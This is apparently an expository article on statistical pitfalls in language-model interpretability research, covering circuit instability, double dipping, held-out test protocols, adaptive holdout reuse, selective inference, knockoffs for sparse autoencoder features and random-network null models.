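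They then drew 100 resamples from the original prompts, with replacement, and used each to search for a circuit. They did this for three tasks and three models with up to about a billion parameters. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.561, measured as the number of edges they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges. The overlap was higher with newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799), which is surprising because resampling is meant to imitate collecting new data. The resampling figure may therefore overstate how much a circuit would change in a real replication.

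Two other papers describe ways to remove edges or components that enter a circuit by chance. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) resampled the prompts to identify edges with consistent scores, which helped find more faithful circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeatedly deletes random examples and leaves out components whose inclusion depends on which examples remain.

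Chance selection can also create false differences between circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model must copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They sorted words into four bands from rare to common, added a mixed control, and searched for circuits in three fresh samples of each. Across five models this gave 75 circuits, which they scored on held-out sequences.

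Most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words had nothing to do with word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, while two from the same band had an overlap of just 0.385. Only 1–2% of the edges that seemed specific to one band reappeared consistently in fresh samples. Adding these edges to the core that all the circuits shared raised accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on the edges' own band. A researcher who had found only one circuit per band and named the extra edges "rare-word edges" would have been describing mostly noise.

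### Narrow scope

A circuit can be stable across fresh samples and still fail on other versions of the same task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found each circuit with 600 prompts, tested it on 200 others, and then tested it on related variants. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one of the two circuits did in 86, and neither did in seven.

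In one task, the model had to recall which object was in a given box. A circuit found on prompts about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on new prompts of that kind, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Rai and colleagues counted a failure only when the shortfall was larger than the variation they found by resampling the test prompts. Chance in the test set is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, though the resampling didn't test for chance in the prompts used to find the circuit.

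Mixing prompts can hide differences in how a model handles them. When Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on a mixture of addition and box problems, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found on one task alone failed on the other, and nearly all the mixed circuit's edges were also in at least one of these single-task circuits. In the forum post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an SAE feature seemed important for IOI on average but was involved only in prompts where the repeated name came first.

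Descriptions of single components can be too broad in the same way. An attention head moves information between tokens, giving each earlier token a score for how much to take from it. An earlier study of IOI had described head 2.6 in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent to analyse such heads, but its experiments did not consistently show this pattern. When the researchers then checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of general text, the previous token received the highest score in only 42% of cases.

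That is still far more often than expected by chance, so the label has some basis. It may also fit IOI sentences better than general text. But it doesn't describe what the head usually does.

### Sensitivity to method

Two analysts can use the same prompts and still find different circuits. Méloux and colleagues studied one model on a task about comparing years, and changed how they combined scores across prompts and which replacement activations they used. One version gave a circuit of 28 edges and the other a circuit of ten. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086, but reproduced the model's answers about equally well.

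A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how it is tested. In the word-copying study, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of testing a circuit. One kept only the edges the search had selected, while the other kept every edge leaving any component with at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under the second, looser test.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, showed that separate data do not solve this problem. They used different prompts to find circuits, to score their faithfulness, and to test how often they reproduced the model's answers. When they compared two circuits of equal size, the one with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, since the scoring and test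 sets had only 100 prompts each. But restoring some of the activations that the scoring procedure had replaced corrected 96 of 100 persistent reversals. The replacements had given the circuits' components unusual inputs, and some circuits happened to work better with these inputs than others did.

The broadest test of analysts' choices is Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Just under half produced a circuit that met the preset rule. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the task and how many components are involved. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that many components in early layers perform the task, and the next most common was that a few components in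 late layers do.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only the layers of same-size circuits, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, versus 38.2% for random circuits. The choice of evaluation metric mattered far more than the sample of prompts. Fixing the metric lowered the original 73.2% disagreement rate by about 14 percentage points, while fixing the seed used to sample prompts lowered it by only 0.1.

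Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that their different-looking circuits did the same job, but Mahale found that circuits from different settings were not interchangeable. The typical pair shared only 4% of its edges, and the circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than chance. Both findings could be true, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words but not the discovery method, while Mahale varied the method. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and these were right on only about half of the prompts. But agreement beyond chance was almost as low for the largest circuits, so the small circuits cannot fully explain the low agreement.

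## How should held-out data be used, and what can it not show?

In 2009, Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed a policy for avoiding circular analysis, in which researchers first ask whether they need to select anything. If they analyse every location and correct for the number of tests, there is no selection to distort the result.

Researchers who want to study a few places in more depth should show that their selection could not bias the test if no effect existed. Choosing a brain region purely by its anatomy meets this condition, because noise in the activity doesn't affect anatomy. Choosing a layer because an earlier paper studied it on different prompts would be similar. If researchers can show this, they should use all their data for the test, since splitting it would reduce precision for no benefit. Otherwise, they should select on one part of the data and test on another.

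Kriegeskorte and colleagues described two fallbacks for when researchers cannot split their data. One is to simulate how the selection distorts the result and account for that distortion, though they knew of no study that had done so. The other, which they considered a last resort, is to label every biased estimate as circular in the text and figures. They also recommended running the whole analysis, including the selection, on random data. A false effect in this test reveals circularity, but finding no effect does not rule it out.

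### Why cross-validation must repeat the selection

Cross-validation wastes less data than a single split. In the five-fold version, a researcher divides the prompts into five parts, uses four for selection and training, and tests on the fifth. The researcher repeats this until each part has been the test set once, then averages the five scores.

A researcher has to select neurons again for each train-test split, using only that split's training prompts. Selecting them once from all the prompts lets every test prompt influence the probe's inputs, as in Example 1 of the 2009 paper.

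Researchers who repeat the selection in each of the five rounds will usually pick somewhat different neurons each time. The average score therefore estimates how well the selection procedure works, not how well any particular set of neurons does. A claim about one named neuron or feature needs its own test set.

### A protocol for one feature

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model has an SAE feature for legal contracts and divides the available documents into three sets. The researcher can explore the first set freely, looking at activations in any layer, and ends up with 50 candidate features.

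The researcher uses the second set to score the 50 candidates at several activation thresholds and choose one feature, layer and threshold. The winning score is too high to report as a result. If all 50 candidates were right 80% of the time and made independent errors, the best would score about 86% on 200 documents by luck.

Before opening the third set, the researcher writes down a prediction that could fail, for example that feature 4,127 in layer 12 will exceed an activation of 3 on at least 80% of contracts and at most 5% of other documents. The researcher then scores the feature once and reports the result, whether or not the prediction holds. If the feature exceeds the threshold on 85% of 200 contracts, the true rate is probably between about 80% and 90%.

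Some recent papers take a similar approach. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), which studies interventions inside language models that use tools, chose where and how strongly to intervene using training and development data, and did not use the evaluation set until those choices were final. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, recorded its plan in git, a version-control system, before computing any held-out number for a model. The plan fixed the data split, the layers, six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each. Each prediction was tested once on the held-out data, and the paper reports the ones that missed their mark.

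Researchers should hold out the kind of thing they want to generalise about. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) compared ways of training SAEs, so their claims were about training runs rather than prompts. They chose one setting using pilot runs, then compared the methods on 13 separate runs of each. They labelled as exploratory any comparison they designed after seeing earlier results.

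### Keeping near-copies together

A random split is not enough if the prompts resemble one another. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart share some of their noise, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues advised researchers to keep each scanning run whole when they divide the data. Prompts written from a template have a similar problem. If "Mary and John went to the store" is in one set and "Alice and Tom went to the store" in the other, a feature that merely responds to "store" can pass the test.

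Researchers should remove duplicates and keep all examples from the same template, document or source in one set. They should check the split even when standard software makes it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports an overlap between training and test data in delphi, a tool for labelling features automatically.

Near-copies also make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts, 100 from each of ten templates, and differences between templates account for a tenth of the variance in scores. The effective number of independent prompts is then 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 92.

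The kind of held-out set determines how broad a claim the result supports:

| Held-out set | What a pass supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same templates | The result holds for these templates, beyond the prompts used to find it | The templates' wording |
| New templates, same dataset or subject | The result does not depend on one wording | Topics or formats common in that dataset |
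| New datasets | The result holds across the kinds of text tested | Something all the datasets share |

The song-meaning neuron in BERT, for example, needed the third kind of test. A researcher who has tested only new prompts from the same templates can still report the result, as long as they limit the claim to those templates.

### How repeated looks use up a test set

A test score is unbiased only if what is being tested does not depend on the test data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when researchers reuse a test set many times. Researchers who fix a list of candidates in advance, such as probes at every layer, can correct for the length of the list. The correction fails when each new choice depends on earlier results.

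Suppose 100 features each give a yes-or-no prediction unrelated to the true label. A researcher checks every feature on the same 1,000 test prompts, reverses the predictions of any that are right less than half the time, and takes the majority prediction of all 100. Each feature is now right slightly more than half the time on those prompts, and taking the majority combines these small advantages. The majority prediction should be right on about 60% of the test prompts, but only 50% of new ones.

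The best single feature would reach only about 54%. Correcting for the 101 tests the researcher ran would not expose the error, because 60% on 1,000 prompts is more than six standard deviations above chance. That correction is too small because the reversals could have produced any of 2¹⁰⁰ different votes.

Dwork and colleagues proved that if earlier looks at the data revealed k bits of information in total, the risk of a misleading final result is at most 2ᵏ times the risk on fresh data. Ten pass-or-fail answers multiply the risk by at most 1,024, so a final test at p < 0.00004 would keep it below 5%. After 100 such answers, the bound offers no protection.

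They also designed a reusable test set, called Thresholdout, which limits how much each use reveals about the test data. The researcher submits a measure, and the algorithm compares its averages on the training data and the hidden test data. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that. If they differ, the researcher receives the test average with random noise added.

The number of measures that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the test set, but the number of times the researcher can overfit grows only with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative partly because of this limit. Thresholdout's guarantee also assumes independent data points, and prompts from shared templates are not independent. Making a new test set would be simpler for most interpretability studies.

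### The cost in statistical power

Splitting the data leaves less for the test, so researchers may miss real effects. Testing on half the data makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. Kriegeskorte and colleagues replied to this objection that researchers use the selection data to get a specific hypothesis to test. Without one, they would have to test a more general hypothesis, which usually takes more data.

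In the 10,000-neuron example, a researcher who tests every neuron needs a threshold of about p < 0.000005 for each to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, while one who has already chosen a single neuron can use p < 0.05. With the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, testing all the neurons takes about 4.5 times as many prompts as testing the chosen one.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues said that if a valid test still lacks power, researchers need more data or must accept the null result. They can also choose a looser significance threshold, such as p < 0.1. This raises the false-positive rate by a known amount, whereas the increase from double dipping is unknown.

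Brain scans are expensive, but researchers can often write or generate new prompts for a language model at little cost. The objection is therefore weaker in interpretability, though it still matters when labels require experts, the behaviour is rare, or the study depends on a small published benchmark. Generated prompts can also be near-copies of one another, so many of them may add little new information.

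### When researchers can validly reuse data

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, object to the general claim that using data more than once invalidates a test. A t-test uses the same data to calculate both a mean and a standard deviation, and it is valid because statisticians worked out how the resulting statistic behaves when there is no effect. Devezer and colleagues argue that the same principle covers selection, so researchers can validly reuse data if the test accounts for the earlier use.

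In one of their examples, a researcher tests whether group 1 has a higher mean than group 2, but only after seeing that it does in the sample. With the usual one-sided threshold of 1.645 standard errors, this test gives false positives 10% of the time instead of 5%. Raising the threshold to 1.96 restores the 5% rate.

The same reasoning can apply to the best of 10,000 neurons. Suppose the best neuron scores 4.2 standard errors above zero and the second-best scores 4.0. A score of 4.2 would give p ≈ 0.00001 for a neuron chosen in advance, but this neuron had to score above 4.0 to be selected. Among neurons with no real effect that score above 4.0, about 42% also exceed 4.2, so the corrected p-value is 0.42. If the best neuron had scored 6.0 and the second-best still 4.0, the corrected p-value would be about 0.00003. This calculation assumes that the neurons' errors are independent and follow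 a known normal distribution.

Statisticians call this approach selective inference. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reviews methods for many kinds of selection, including choosing variables for a regression and finding regions of interest. These methods need an exact description of the selection rule, which is hard to specify when a researcher chose a feature because it looked interesting. A fresh test set is therefore usually more practical.

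Devezer and colleagues' objection applies more to the slogan that data "may be used only once" than to the 2009 policy, which permits reuse when the test is independent of the selection. They also argue that preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) is not necessary for a valid test, and not sufficient either, since a researcher can preregister a bad plan. Researchers using the three-set protocol write down the prediction for a narrower purpose, so that readers can check that the third set did not influence it.

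### Knockoffs for SAE features

Knockoffs are another way to select features and control false positives without splitting the data. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used them to look for features that help predict whether a film review is positive. The SAE had 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia-70M, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences. This step ignored the sentiment labels, so it should not bias the test, but the results do not cover the other 32,256 features.

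For each of the 512 features, Enkhbayar generated a synthetic "knockoff". Knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real features but add no information about the label. A regression then used the real features and the knockoffs together. Each feature's score, W, was the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A feature that adds nothing should be as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many large positive ones are due to chance. The method selects features with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

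(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

This procedure selected 129 features, so at most 11 other features had equally large negative scores. The 10% target is for the average share of false selections over many repetitions, so the share among these 129 could be higher. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that imitate the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is a rough fit for SAE features that are often zero. One of the top features was active on only 5% of the inputs.

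The paper's only accuracy figure, 77.4%, comes from the training data, so it does not show how well the features predict sentiment in new reviews. Enkhbayar also describes the unselected 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, but the method may have left out a feature for other reasons. The feature's effect may be too weak to detect, it may duplicate a feature that the regression already used, or it may represent something unrelated to sentiment.

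### What an untrained network can do

Even an independent test set cannot show that a network learned what a probe finds in it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Without correction for multiple tests, their analysis found voxels that seemed to respond. In the AI version, a probe used the activations of a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still predicted the sentiment of film reviews with nontrivial cross-validated accuracy.

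The probe can succeed without overfitting. Random layers scramble their input but preserve much of the information about which words it contains, and words like "awful" also predict sentiment in new reviews.

The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many networks with the same architecture and random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks).

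With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, and 20 are enough to get below 0.05. In a test on 1,000 reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of it. The gap between trained and random tended to grow in later layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random versions.

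The choice of null model determines what the test can show. To test a probe that predicted the coordinates of places, the researchers randomised Pythia-160M's layers but kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The final layers of the trained network did significantly better than the random layers. Shuffling the labels, as Wu and colleagues did to check their own location probes, rules out chance but cannot separate what the layers compute from what the embeddings already contain.

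### Passing every null model

A feature can beat null models on held-out data and still have the wrong label. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, none of the meaningless features passed the labelling test, but fewer than half of the strongest labelled features passed the removal test on separate text, a gap that double dipping cannot explain.

The removal test may have caused some of the failures. To check its sensitivity, the researchers removed directions constructed to influence the labelled word. In the two SAEs from the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, and 40% of the labelled features passed. In the two from the larger model, removing the constructed directions often had the wrong effect, so failing the test there is weak evidence against a label. When the researchers instead switched features on where they were normally inactive, 65% passed,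 and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

Held-out data also cannot fix a measure that does not test the claim. The same study examined linear maps that supposedly matched one network's activations to another's. It accepted a map if the map predicted the activations well or if CKA, a common measure of similarity between networks, was above 0.5. But CKA compares the two sets of activations and ignores the map, so rotating the map at random leaves the score unchanged. On held-out data, this rule accepted 12 of 20 meaningless maps. The researchers rejected all 20 after changing one network's activations, carrying the change through each map, and comparing the effects on the two networks' outputs.

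Held-out accuracy also won't reveal a confound that occurs in both halves of a split. For example, if 90% of the false statements in a dataset contain the word "not", compared with 10% of the true ones, a probe trained to recognise false statements could score 90% on held-out statements from the same source by detecting only "not". To expose this, the researcher has to suspect the confound and build a test set in which "not" is equally common in true and false statements, where the probe's accuracy will fall to 50%. Splitting the data may also leave bias in the selection rule, as when ranking neurons by linear correlation missed the ones that respond most to mid-range numbers.

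### Information that the network does not use

A probe can also find information that the network learned but does not use for the behaviour in question. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that this test can also mislead, because other components may compensate for one that researchers switch off. *Position* (2026), which calls on researchers to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims, notes that an effect from replacing one component's activation does not show that the circuit is complete or that no parallel route exists.

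*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a tiny network to illustrate the problem. Its input is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Either component alone gives the right output for every input when the other is set to 0. Three circuits (A, B, and both together) are therefore perfectly faithful, and no amount of held-out data can distinguish between them.

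A different intervention can distinguish the circuits. If the researcher forces A to 1 when the input is 0, the network's output changes to 1, which the circuit containing only B fails to predict. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both components remains. The researcher knows which interventions to try in this example, but finding them in a large network is an open problem.
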